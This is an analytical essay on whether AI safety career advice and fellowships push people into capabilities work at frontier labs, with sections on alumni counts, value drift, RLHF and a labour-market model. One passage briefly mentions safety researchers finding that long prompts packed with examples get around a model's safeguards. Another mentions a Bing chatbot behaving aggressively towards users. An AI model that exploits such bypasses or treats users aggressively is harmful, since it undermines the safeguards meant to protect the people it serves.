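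If 7% to 10% of all 446 fellows eventually do capabilities work, that is about 30 to 45 people. Fewer would be training frontier models, since some will be at small companies or in university departments. This is a guess about recent cohorts based on a forum comment about earlier ones, so I would trust only its order of magnitude.

It would help if someone other than MATS did the counting. Kidd, now the programme's chief executive, has written that an independent analysis by a capable team is obviously preferable to one led by the programme or a funder. He worries that such a team would need people with serious expertise in AI safety strategy, who are hard to hire. Measuring how much a programme reduces the risk of catastrophe does take that expertise, but finding out who works on which team at which company is much simpler, and the researcher with 647 profiles has already done a good part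 of it.

### How the categories change the totals

Even with perfect records of everyone's employer and job title, people could still disagree about who works on capabilities. Of the three alumni who chose "capabilities" in the MATS survey, the one at the start-up incubator described the work as boosting safety. Another was doing "alignment and pretraining" and had to choose a single category, and someone else with the same job could easily have chosen alignment. In a survey with one capabilities worker in its statistics, one such choice doubles the total or reduces it to zero.

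Larger groups have the same problem. On the later MATS figures, 100 alumni would split into 80 in safety, 10 in capabilities and 10 elsewhere. If a critic thinks a quarter of the safety jobs mainly make current models more useful to customers, and counts them as capabilities work, the ratio falls from 8:1 to 2:1, with 60 in safety and 30 in capabilities.

A defender of MATS could reclassify people in the other direction. If half of the 10 capabilities workers are at companies nowhere near the frontier, the defender might count only the other five, which makes the ratio 16:1. The critic's and defender's ratios differ by a factor of eight only because they classify 25 people differently.

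Some of this disagreement is about what the safety research does, and better alumni data can't settle that. But readers could apply their own definitions of "safety" if the data came in a table with separate rows for lab safety teams, lab pretraining teams, other lab jobs, nonprofits, government, universities and start-ups. Such a table would be easy enough to publish and far more useful than a single percentage.

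The table would also need to show who had moved from one kind of work to another. The published figures are snapshots, so a fellow who joined a safety team in 2023 and moved to pretraining in 2025 would count as a success in the earlier snapshot and as a capabilities researcher in the later one. Anthropic's figures for its own fellowship have the same limitation, since they don't show what fellows were doing two years after they joined the company.

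### Open Philanthropy's AI fellows

In 2018, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began funding doctoral students in machine learning through its AI Fellowship. It chose 25 people in the first three years, at an expected cost of about $5.9 million. The grants came from its budget for potential risks from advanced AI.

Unlike MATS, the Open Phil AI Fellowship paid for up to five years of a doctorate and let fellows decide which research would be most valuable. According to *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, Open Philanthropy selected the first seven fellows from more than 180 applicants for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI central to their research. Someone could meet that standard without being especially afraid of a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy thought that AI progress would most likely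 make people much better off, though it also saw significant risks.

Noam Brown, one of the seven, was then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon and had already built Libratus, the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. After some years at Meta, he joined OpenAI as a research scientist working on multi-step reasoning. He shared the credit for o1, a model that spends longer working through a problem before it answers, according to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025). Other leading companies soon released similar models.

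This is clearly capabilities work, and it was important. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) calls reasoning models "a new dimension for scaling". Developers had improved their models mainly by spending more on training, while a normal ChatGPT answer cost less than a cent to produce. Reasoning models made it worthwhile to spend much more on each answer as well.

Michael Janner, from the same class, also went to OpenAI, where as of April 2025 he worked on large-scale language modelling, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT. He doesn't describe any of this as safety work, although some reinforcement learning is used to control what models do.

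Other members of the class went elsewhere. Gauthier, who spent time at Google Brain and OpenAI before the fellowship, is now a postdoctoral scholar at the University of California, San Francisco, where he studies how people understand and produce language. In 2024, Bosch's *Our People* listed Felix Berkenkamp as a research scientist whose interests included how a system can explore safely while it learns by trial and error.

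Chris Maddison is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto who wants to build AI models for medicine and biology. His *Biography* also lists him as a research scientist at DeepMind, so a researcher counting alumni could classify him as either an academic or a lab employee. He already worked at DeepMind when he received the fellowship, and had been a founding member of the AlphaGo project, so the fellowship didn't bring him there.

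The best-known fellow from the following year is Aidan Gomez, now co-founder and chief executive of Cohere, which builds large language models. He had earlier helped write the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's models, according to AI for Good's *Commissioner — Aidan Gomez*. That paper came out in 2017, two years before his fellowship, so Open Philanthropy's money didn't produce the transformer.

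Open Philanthropy knew what kind of research it was supporting. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* describes Gomez's work on scaling single neural networks towards trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and mentions his interest in the risks of machine learning. Making networks much larger is very close to what 80,000 Hours later said had sped up AI the most.

Open Philanthropy's ten fellows of 2020 were similarly varied. They included Ethan Perez, who now does safety research at Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, who was trying to work out the components of safe AI. They also included Cody Coleman, who was working on cheaper ways to produce state-of-the-art models, and Dami Choi, who wanted to make training faster, more reliable and easier to interpret. A grant for reducing the risks from AI therefore funded some research that Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours consultation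 would probably have told people to avoid.

At least two of the 25 fellows went on to build more capable models at OpenAI, and another runs a company that makes language models. That makes at least 12%, since not all of the others have been traced. This is slightly above the 10% estimated from the later MATS figures, but the comparison doesn't mean much because the two programs selected people differently. Open Philanthropy was choosing some of the strongest young machine learning researchers in the world, whom the labs would have wanted anyway, while MATS asks its applicants for a commitment to safety.

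Brown's career also shows that a count of alumni can miss how much each person's work mattered. A table would list him as one capabilities researcher out of 25, the same as someone who spent two years fixing bugs in training code. Yet he was part of a small group whose work on reasoning models changed what every leading company was trying to build. If a fellowship had real influence over just one person in a group like that, it could matter more than the careers of all its other alumni. There's no sign that this fellowship had much influence on Brown, who was a leading researcher on planning in games before he got the money and moved from poker to reasoning by way of Meta.

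### The people nobody has counted

The largest gap in the data is where people advised by 80,000 Hours now work. There is no published dataset, only Todd's remark in 2021 that "several" had reached leading research centres. 80,000 Hours has advised more people than all nine fellowships in the independent count have trained, and the dispute is about its advice more than anyone else's.

Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey doesn't provide the missing data. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that respondents included people at AI labs, so some of the fifth who named 80,000 Hours as an influence may well work at one. But Coefficient Giving asked people already in the field or close to it what had influenced them. Testing whether the advice sped up AI would require starting with the people who received it and finding out where they went.

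The difference matters because the first approach tends to miss the people critics worry about. An engineer might talk to an 80,000 Hours adviser in 2019, join a lab to learn, move to a pretraining team and gradually lose interest in safety. By 2023 that engineer would no longer be doing anything the survey's designers would recognise as work on catastrophic risks, and would probably never receive the questions. A colleague who followed the same advice but stayed on a safety team would be much easier to find.

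The essay's author also warns that respondents may have been thinking about programmes the funder supports, because the funder was running the survey. Most of the influences respondents reported date from 2020 to 2022, so the survey can't show what effect 80,000 Hours' 2023 review had.

80,000 Hours could answer much of this itself by looking up the jobs of 300 people picked at random from the more than 3,000 who credit it with changing their career plans. If the true share doing capabilities work at frontier companies is around 10%, a sample that size would estimate it to within about three or four percentage points. 80,000 Hours would still have to decide what counts as capabilities work, but it could publish the job titles without names and let critics classify the jobs themselves.

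Even that would leave out people who never spoke to an adviser. Someone might read the 2023 review, find an opening at OpenAI or Anthropic on the job board and apply without telling anyone at 80,000 Hours. Only the labs could easily find these people, by asking new staff how they heard about the job.

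## How safety-motivated staff come to advance capabilities

In the best-documented cases, people who feared AI when they joined stayed worried about it and still made it more capable. Others probably do gradually stop caring after they arrive, as many people suspect.

### Jobs taken to learn

Some people take a capabilities job for the experience and mean to move to safety work later. Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours consultation thought this was a good plan for many junior technical staff, but also described how people can get comfortable, keep being promoted, and never get around to the most important safety work. This can happen even to someone who sincerely intends to move, such as a researcher who has just taken charge of a team and puts the move off by a year at a time.

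Nobody knows how common this is. The two MATS alumni who described their work as pretraining at Anthropic may have had such a plan, but their survey answers were only a few words long. One was also working on alignment and so may already have been partway through the move.

Nicholas Joseph, who runs pretraining at Anthropic, doubts that people should take capabilities jobs to learn. In a May 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he largely agreed with Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism of taking such jobs to build career capital. Joseph thought that tens of people had worked on large language models in 2021, compared with thousands by 2024. He had become better at his job since 2021, but thought he had probably had far more potential for impact then. He also said the field was so new that people could contribute without years of preparation.

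If he's right, someone who spends two years on capabilities work first will reach safety work later than necessary and find it more crowded. Joseph hires for capabilities jobs, so he had an incentive to tell listeners the experience would be good for them.

### Going where the company needs people

Only one remark by 80,000 Hours supports the idea that companies steer safety applicants towards other work, and 80,000 Hours didn't name the companies or say whether anyone accepted such work. But the idea is plausible, because capabilities teams want many of the same skills and often have more vacancies than safety teams.

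Joseph's interview shows a milder form of steering. Wiblin asked him to make the case for working at Anthropic as a way to help the future go well, and then asked about vacancies. Joseph first mentioned the team that tests models for dangerous abilities. He then advertised jobs on his own team for research engineers to improve the models and performance engineers to make them run efficiently on specialised chips. All of this appears in the published transcript under the heading "AI safety roles at Anthropic". A listener already worried about AI could easily have applied for a pretraining job as a result.

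Expert 1 expected that applicants could also shift their roles towards safety projects a reasonable fraction of the time. The expert advised them to ask about a company's safety teams instead of assuming that they must choose between a pure capabilities job and nothing.

Sometimes a company temporarily assigns its safety staff to other work. Before Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, a series of problems left Joseph's team short of people for a critical research project. At a staff retreat, he asked Ethan Perez, one of the company's safety leads, for help. Perez and most of his team started on the project there and worked on it for two weeks.

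Joseph told this story to explain why he felt better about his own job. To him, it showed that the safety team also thought it critical for Anthropic to stay at the frontier. It also shows that safety researchers can do capabilities work without changing jobs, so a survey of MATS alumni or Open Philanthropy fellows would still have counted them as safety researchers. Two weeks is only about 4% of a working year, but a company is likely to ask for this kind of help when the help matters most.

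A company can also close a safety team. After the resignations in spring 2024, OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which it had promised 20% of its computing power. Team members who stayed had to find other work at OpenAI, where most jobs advance capabilities.

People who join a lab for one particular team risk ending up in capabilities work, but the best-known members of the superalignment team, such as Jan Leike, resigned instead. It is less clear what happened to the team's junior staff, who had less choice about where to go.

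### Capabilities work as a safety plan

Joseph himself came to AI through worries about safety and went on to lead capabilities work. A summary of Y Combinator's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (2025) describes his path from economics and concern about AI to pretraining, and links his early interest in the subject to the charity evaluator GiveWell. He spent several years in robotics, where he struggled to get a machine to locate an object to pick up. At OpenAI he trained models to write code, which he found "shockingly easy" by comparison. He left with Dario and Daniela Amodei to found Anthropic, and by May 2024 he managed more than 40 people training its models.

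Joseph says he hasn't drifted away from safety. In his view, a lot of safety research depends on advances in capabilities, so he doesn't think of the two as separate efforts racing each other. He cites a study in which Anthropic's safety researchers found that people could get around a model's safeguards by putting a very large number of examples in the prompt. They could only discover this once they had a model that could read very long prompts.

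The example is less convincing than it looks, because a model that can't read long prompts doesn't have this weakness. The capability created the problem that the researchers then found. Finding it early was still useful for Anthropic if its competitors were about to build similar models, but that argument rests on competition rather than on what safety research needs.

Wiblin objected more broadly that researchers hadn't come close to learning everything they could from existing models, so it wasn't obvious why Anthropic needed to train a stronger one. Joseph agreed there was a lot left to do. But he expected safety work to be better targeted as AI approached human abilities, and he wanted Anthropic at the frontier partly so that other labs would follow its example. His answer is a good reason to give safety researchers access to advanced models once they exist, but a much weaker reason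 to build those models sooner.

Joseph told people considering capabilities jobs that they could be helping to create something really dangerous. He advised them to ask how a lab expects its capabilities work to lead to a better outcome, to get the views of safety researchers outside the lab, and to check the lab's governance and record. He also said there was no work at Anthropic that he would refuse to contribute to. He said that if he thought a project was bad for the world, he would write a document making his case to the person responsible, because if he opted out, somebody else would do the work.

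The usual precautions against value drift, such as keeping old friends and saving enough money to quit, would do little to change a career like this. Joseph could have done both and still concluded that leading pretraining was the best thing he could do. Whether he is right depends on Anthropic's effect on the world, which he can't judge just by examining his own motives.

### How views change among colleagues

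Another possibility is value drift. Expert 4 imagined someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends with AI researchers, comes to admire the systems, and ends up agreeing that people exaggerate the risks. This person never hears an argument that would have convinced them before they joined. The expert said only that such a story would not be surprising, and gave no actual case.

Expert 1 said that, in their experience, people at capabilities labs tend to "have or develop" the view that alignment will be fairly easy. The expert attributed much of this to conformity and motivated reasoning. But people who already think alignment is easy are also more likely to take these jobs, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody's views changed. Surveying the same people before they joined and again two years later could separate the two explanations.

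80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, because the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously. Evan Hubinger still leads a team at Anthropic despite his high estimate of the danger, which is good evidence for this.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, largely because Zarkesh believed the world would be better off if the people building advanced AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh's first job was reinforcement learning research to help models use computers, which is capabilities work. Zarkesh later led a team building infrastructure for the company's researchers, resigned in about August 2026, and published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that November (Zarkesh, 2026).

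Zarkesh still considers Anthropic's staff sincere and altruistic, and thinks this is part of the problem. People who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so to compromise on safety when caution would mean falling behind. They also have a reason to think badly of those rivals, especially OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, because Anthropic's contribution to the race is much harder to justify if OpenAI is nearly as responsible.

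In Zarkesh's account, the same incentive affects individuals, because altruistic people find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work might be doing harm. Zarkesh had been proud of the work, and describes a position in which "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". Colleagues couldn't easily correct this motivated reasoning because they were intelligent, well-meaning people who shared it. Zarkesh questioned Anthropic's impact while working there, but didn't see the full extent of the bias until after leaving.

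This differs from Expert 4's story because the employee never has to decide that AI is safe. Someone can work harder on capabilities because they believe that AI is terribly dangerous and that the other companies can't be trusted. Spending time with people who worry about AI, as Expert 4 advised, would not help much if they all worry about the same competitor.

A company's strategy can also change while an employee stays in the same job. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually saw progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Someone who joined under the first strategy might not have agreed to the last one if Anthropic had proposed it at the interview. But the changes were spread over five years, so each could seem like a small and reasonable response to competition.

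Zarkesh's letter is one person's interpretation and can't show how many employees reason this way. OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff in 2024 gave people at Anthropic some good reasons to distrust the company, even if they also had an incentive to do so. In the three months after resigning, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. These could have corrected some biases or introduced new ones, although Zarkesh says the reservations began before the resignation.

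A month earlier, Vendrov (2026), another former employee, had made a similar complaint in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*. He writes that a "fear-greed complex" was paralysing at Anthropic about three years before and has since spread throughout the San Francisco Bay Area. He thinks that people at Anthropic will generally do whatever increases the company's power as long as it doesn't make them look like the bad guys, or at least doesn't make them look worse than Altman. He adds that many of them are genuinely trying to do good.

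Vendrov openly tries to tell a story, and the essay includes an imagined scene of the founders meeting in a tent, so it is weaker evidence than Zarkesh's account of a particular job. But both writers describe people who judge themselves against a rival. By that standard, employees can accept almost any amount of capabilities work if they believe OpenAI would do it less carefully.

### Pay that makes leaving expensive

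Frontier companies pay staff partly in shares, which usually vest over several years, so employees receive them in stages and lose the rest if they leave. Suppose a company grants a researcher shares worth $2 million, vesting evenly over four years. Leaving after two years would cost the researcher $1 million, or $4 million if the share price had quadrupled. So the more successful the company becomes, the more expensive it is for staff to leave over doubts about what it is doing.

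80,000 Hours warns of these "golden handcuffs" but doesn't say how many people stay because of them, and those who do have little reason to say so. Coxon and Zarkesh both left Anthropic, so the handcuffs don't stop everyone from leaving.

Pay explains why people stay at a company better than it explains why they do capabilities work there. According to Kidd, labs pay safety staff the same rates as everyone else, so a pretraining researcher could presumably move to a safety team without a large pay cut. Pay matters most when the safety teams have no vacancies, or when the person has concluded they should leave the company.

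Giving the money away solves only part of the problem. In the discussion of Carlsmith's move, an Anthropic employee described a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, the most the company would match, and expected to donate most of the rest. This greatly reduces the employee's personal interest in the share price. But the charities benefit when the price rises, and resigning before the shares vest would cost them money, which an altruistic employee might find harder to accept than losing their own.

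### Safety research that improves the product

A person can also speed up AI while still doing safety work, and the most important example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, which isn't the same as answering questions. If somebody asks a pretrained model for a cake recipe, it may write one or it may write five more requests for recipes, because web pages contain lists like that. The model may be able to produce a good recipe, but the user has to word the prompt cleverly to get it.

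OpenAI tackled this problem with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), the company started with prompts customers had sent to an earlier model and recruited 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI to label data.

1. Labellers write good answers to some of the prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. Labellers compare different answers that the model gives to the same prompt. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer.
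3. The main model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the standard version of the method, the difference between two scores determines the predicted preference:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the labellers' choices as well as possible. The reward model can then judge far more answers than people have time to read.

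OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when the researchers put a few worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, so some of InstructGPT's advantage came from saving users the trouble of writing good prompts. The small model was much better than the large one at giving people what they asked for, which a chatbot has to do, though it hadn't learned more about the world.

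Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI from 2017 for safety reasons. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to judge a model's actions and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected this to fail for systems whose actions people couldn't evaluate, but wanted to get the basic version working so that researchers could move on to the harder problems.

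The work then moved towards products in stages, none of which required anyone to abandon their concern about safety. Christiano's group first showed that learning from human feedback was practical. From 2018 a larger team under Geoffrey Irving applied it to language models, building a lot of infrastructure, and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left, and they improved the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products and became a separate group.

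In 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano defended doing this research. He argued that researchers learn more by building a basic solution and watching it fail than by predicting its failures, and that more ambitious methods need the same technical ingredients. He thought it had added little to profits so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that other people would eventually have developed the technique, and that holding it back might only have hidden how capable the models were, which would have made later progress more sudden.

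A critic replied that the technique was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had just started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The critic compared ChatGPT's effect to that of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought the chat format and free access mattered more, along with improvements to the underlying model that the public hadn't noticed yet.

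The two disagreed less once they had defined their terms. The critic was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was probably willing to accept. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic thought the effect was more like eight to sixteen weeks and credited human feedback with at least half of it, or at least four to eight weeks. On Christiano's view, human feedback accounted for much less than the one to four weeks, because a chatbot trained only on good examples would have caused nearly as much excitement.

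Ambiguous evidence on that last point soon emerged. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that behaved aggressively towards some users. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had not used human feedback in this way, and the critic relied on that guess to argue that the alternatives weren't good enough for a commercial product. Another commenter pointed out that the chatbot also repeated itself far more than some earlier models trained without the technique, and thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

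In a note he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had made him one of the 100 people who had done the most to speed up AI, but not one of the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was at OpenAI, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Those two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. But he called them wild guesses, and he was assessing his own work.

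Christiano admitted that he had expected the more ambitious safety methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small models, but they needed models roughly a hundred times larger. Researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop learning from human feedback and spent those years on other safety problems. This weakens the case for doing the work early, but not for the technique itself. He also thought that critics would have a stronger argument if they objected to safety-motivated people training language models at all, rather than focusing on human feedback.

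Expert 8 in the 80,000 Hours consultation warned that even a pure gain in safety can do harm if it hides evidence of a later problem or encourages a company to release a system it would otherwise have considered too risky. Christiano answered a similar objection to training models with human feedback. He said that researchers can still train models without it when they want to study the underlying problems, and that companies would otherwise have found cruder ways to hide them.

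### Moves from capabilities to safety

People also move towards safety, sometimes because of good arguments. Bengio and Coxon both spent years making AI more capable and then came to oppose the race to build it. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical alignment research.

None of the three clearly took a capabilities job to learn and then used the experience in safety work. Bengio didn't start out worried, Christiano was doing safety research all along, and Coxon left the industry. Expert 1 would have been most excited by alignment researchers who spend some time at the labs and some outside them, and Christiano's career comes closest to that.

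The largest reported move towards safety was by Anthropic, which Zarkesh says recently reassigned "a substantial number" of capabilities researchers to safety. Zarkesh counts this among the company's meaningful sacrifices, but doesn't give a figure or say how long the reassignment will last. If it is large and permanent, it could outweigh many individual moves from safety to capabilities, and some of the reassigned researchers may finally get the safety jobs they had planned to take years earlier. But Anthropic can also move people back when it needs them, as shown by the two weeks Perez's team spent on Opus.

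## What would have happened without the advice

The advice may make no difference even when someone follows it, joins a frontier company and spends years making its models more capable. They might have applied anyway, because the work is interesting and the pay is very good, or the company might have hired someone equally good. The evidence about applicants comes mostly from surveys by the organisations that give the advice or fund it. Whether the companies would have found equally good people can be judged only from simple economics and a little evidence about hiring and pay.

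### Would the same people have joined anyway?

In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people, who listed the four things that had most influenced their current careers. They could write anything, including "my partner". A fifth named 80,000 Hours as an influence, and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, came up in 11% of the answers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was supporting. Coefficient Giving hasn't published the survey in full, but it told 80,000 Hours that the organisation had influenced about the same proportion of respondents as in its autumn 2020 survey, which got 217 responses.

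These numbers make it hard to believe that this effort had no effect. But people can name the advice as an influence even if they would have ended up in the same job without it.

The 60% figure also depends on how many of the items on the list the team funds, and it funds most of the usual ways into the field. If it had funded a few more, the figure would have risen even if no one's career had changed. Respondents may also have given the funder's other grantees too much credit, since many respondents presumably hoped for its money too.

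Eli Rose, who ran the 2020 survey, described it as "primarily data about success stories". It included very few people who had started towards this kind of work and then given up. To find out what a programme caused, you need to compare people who took part with similar people who didn't, and neither survey was designed to do that.

Individual stories help a bit more because people sometimes mention what they would have done instead. Neel Nanda, who nearly went into finance, already knew some of the people 80,000 Hours introduced him to but hadn't had the initiative to contact them. Once he joined Anthropic and found that interpretability suited him, he thought it "pretty overdetermined" that he would stay in AI safety. So a single phone call may have mattered a lot at the start of his career but would have mattered very little two years later.

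Other people say the programmes got them into the field sooner. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says he would probably have entered it "regardless", but credits a career grant and the GovAI fellowship with making it happen much sooner. Catherine Brewer, also at Coefficient Giving, thinks knowing people at Oxford who already worried about AI saved her perhaps six months. If the advice got someone to a lab in 2022 instead of 2024, it added two years of work rather than a whole career. Those two years could still matter a lot if Nicholas Joseph is right that individuals had far more influence when the field was tiny.

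Several organisations may also have influenced the same person's career. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 59% said that the Centre for Effective Altruism had influenced their plans too. Ethan Perez, the Anthropic safety lead, is a former Open Philanthropy fellow, and 80,000 Hours lists him as a success story on its website. If either organisation's influence would have been enough, removing one would not have changed his career, but removing both might have. The acceleration claim is about the combined effect of career advice, fellowships and community norms, which could be large even if removing any one organisation would have made little difference.

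### What 80,000 Hours has found about itself

80,000 Hours has been trying to measure its effect on careers for over a decade. In an early survey, 80,000 Hours (2014) asked 205 people whether it had caused them to significantly change their career plans, adding "Please be brutally honest." Of these, 66 (32%) said yes. It also asked what people had planned before and after, used the answers to judge which changes were significant, and warned that these judgements were prone to bias.

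By 2018, 80,000 Hours was sorting career changes into categories worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. The rating depended on how likely the change would have been without its help, and on how much the change was likely to increase or reduce the good the person did. Ratings could be negative, so in principle someone it had talked into a harmful job would count against it, but only if the evaluator recognised the job as harmful. An evaluator who trusted OpenAI would have given a positive score to a researcher who joined it, while Joe Rogero would presumably have given the same person a negative one.

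Later evaluations used two main counts. 80,000 Hours (2020) reported 11 new "top plan changes", after removing one that no longer met its standard, and 188 "criteria-based" ones. Commenters on a two-year review by 80,000 Hours (2023) quote the 2022 user survey, in which 1,021 people said that the organisation had increased their impact. Only 266 of them met the criteria, which required that they had taken a different job or graduate course and that there was at least a 30% chance they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. If the respondents judged those chances correctly, at least about 80 of these changes would not have happened without it. The organisation considered 19 cases the most impressive.

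These 266 people work on all the problems 80,000 Hours covers, so the ones at AI companies must be a much smaller group.

Brenton Mayer, who was responsible for these evaluations until late 2022, has acknowledged weaknesses in them. The most detailed measure relies mainly on interviews by 80,000 Hours' own staff, and people may say what the interviewers want to hear. Evaluators often disagree with each other about the same case, and sometimes with their own earlier ratings. Mayer adds that the measure leaves out externalities, meaning effects on people outside the case. These would presumably include speeding up AI.

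80,000 Hours also counts placements. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reports that it knew of 142 people who found jobs or other opportunities through its job board in 2024, and it thinks the true number could be up to three times as high. Some people have found roles at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind this way. But a placement shows only where someone found the advert, and a person already determined to work at Anthropic could have found the same job on the company's website.

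The organisation's headhunting service, which sends employers lists of promising candidates, has examined this more carefully. The review describes 15 cases in which a search led to someone taking a role that otherwise "likely wouldn't have been filled". In each case, the employer wasn't already considering the person, and the person hadn't applied by another route. This is good evidence that the employer wouldn't otherwise have hired that person, but it doesn't show that the job would have stayed empty, since the employer could have hired somebody else. An earlier 80,000 Hours fundraising page described 14 such cases more accurately, as people taking roles that "they" likely wouldn't otherwise have filled.

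Comparing people who narrowly got an advice call from 80,000 Hours to people who narrowly missed one would be far more informative than another survey of satisfied users. In 2024 the organisation received 9,444 applications for advice and held 1,317 calls. It could take a few hundred applicants from each side of the cutoff and look up where they work now. The two groups should be fairly similar in ability and motivation, so if many more of the advised group were at frontier companies, the calls would be the most likely reason. MATS could do the same with applicants who reached its final stage. Neither organisation seems to have published such a comparison.

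### MATS's claim about its fellows

Kidd argued in 2023 that most MATS fellows would have worked in AI even without the programme. The typical fellow was doing a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. Mentors also tended to choose people who were already involved in AI.

Kidd inferred this from fellows' backgrounds and gave no figures on what they would otherwise have done. The inference is reasonable for someone halfway through a doctorate in machine learning, but less so for a physicist, who might have gone into finance. Working in AI also includes many jobs outside frontier companies, and some of them, such as building fraud detection software for a bank, would not have brought dangerous systems any closer.

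Kidd's claim and the funder's view that programmes like MATS have large effects on careers can both be true if the programmes mostly change what people do within AI. For instance, a programme might persuade someone headed for an ordinary machine learning job to do safety research instead. But some fellows may have reached frontier companies only because of the fellowship, even though they would have worked in AI anyway.

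### Would the company have hired someone just as good?

80,000 Hours doesn't find very convincing the argument that taking a slightly harmful job at a frontier company makes no real difference because one of the many other applicants would have done it. Hiring isn't perfect, but a job offer is still evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. The organisation also takes high salaries and fast hiring as signs that these companies are short of talent, so more willing people should mean more work gets done. It adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

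Ignoring replaceability amounts to assuming that each recruit increases the number of people employed by one. The textbook model of supply and demand gives a rough idea of how wrong that assumption could be.

In the model, the demand elasticity, D, is the percentage increase in the number of staff companies want when pay falls by 1%. The supply elasticity, S, is the percentage increase in the number of people willing to do the work when pay rises by 1%. Suppose the advice increases the number of people willing to do the work by b% at any given level of pay.

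1. With more people to choose from, companies don't have to pay as much, so pay falls by some percentage, x.
2. Because staff are cheaper, companies want D × x percent more of them.
3. The advice adds b% to the number of willing people, but lower pay puts some others off, so the total rises by only b − (S × x) percent.
4. Pay stops falling when companies want as many people as are willing to work, which means that D × x = b − (S × x), and so x = b ÷ (D + S).

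Employment therefore rises by D × x, or:

rise in employment = b × D ÷ (D + S)

Each extra willing worker adds D ÷ (D + S) of a job. For example, suppose an industry has 1,000 researchers, D is 1 and S is 0.5, and advice persuades ten more people to join. Pay falls by about 0.67%, so companies employ about 6.7 more researchers, or two thirds of a job for each newcomer. The other 3.3 jobs would have gone to people who were willing to work at the old pay but now do something else.

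If companies have a fixed number of places, D is zero and newcomers add no jobs, so only the difference in quality between each recruit and the runner-up matters. If a recruit gets 10% more done than the runner-up would have, that adds the equivalent of a tenth of a job. At the other extreme, if a company hires every candidate who is good enough, at the going rate, D is very large and each newcomer adds almost a whole job.

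Supply also affects how many people the newcomers displace. They mostly displace others if S is large, meaning thousands of qualified people would join for slightly more money, but they displace very few if S is small because hardly anyone else can do the work.

The elasticities have to describe the whole industry. OpenAI can probably replace a lost researcher quickly by hiring one from Google DeepMind, but that leaves Google DeepMind with a vacancy. So a researcher who is easy for one company to replace may still add to the industry's total capabilities work.

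The model is a reasonable guide even though real companies don't cut pay whenever another good applicant turns up. They can respond in similar ways, such as by spending less on recruiters or no longer outbidding competitors.

### Which case fits the frontier companies?

Job adverts give some idea of how the companies are growing. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed open roles in early March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. Research made up 12% of the open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

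OpenAI's 21 vacancies related to designing its own chips were 3% of its listed roles, which implies roughly 700 listings in total and about 50 in research. But as Denain and Hutcheson note, one listing might lead to one hire, ten or none. If one advert for research engineers can lead to ten hires, the company is probably hiring people who meet its standard rather than filling a specific position. Still, a company with exactly 50 research positions to fill would also advertise them, so the adverts alone can't rule out a fixed headcount.

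Money probably doesn't limit hiring. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. If another 1,000 researchers cost $1 million each per year (an invented figure), Anthropic would spend less than 1% of that cash on them a year.

Computing power might be a tighter limit. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has committed to buy about $800 billion of it and will need more. If researchers are already queuing for chips to run their experiments, a company may not want many more researchers, even if they are cheap to hire. Managers' time is also limited.

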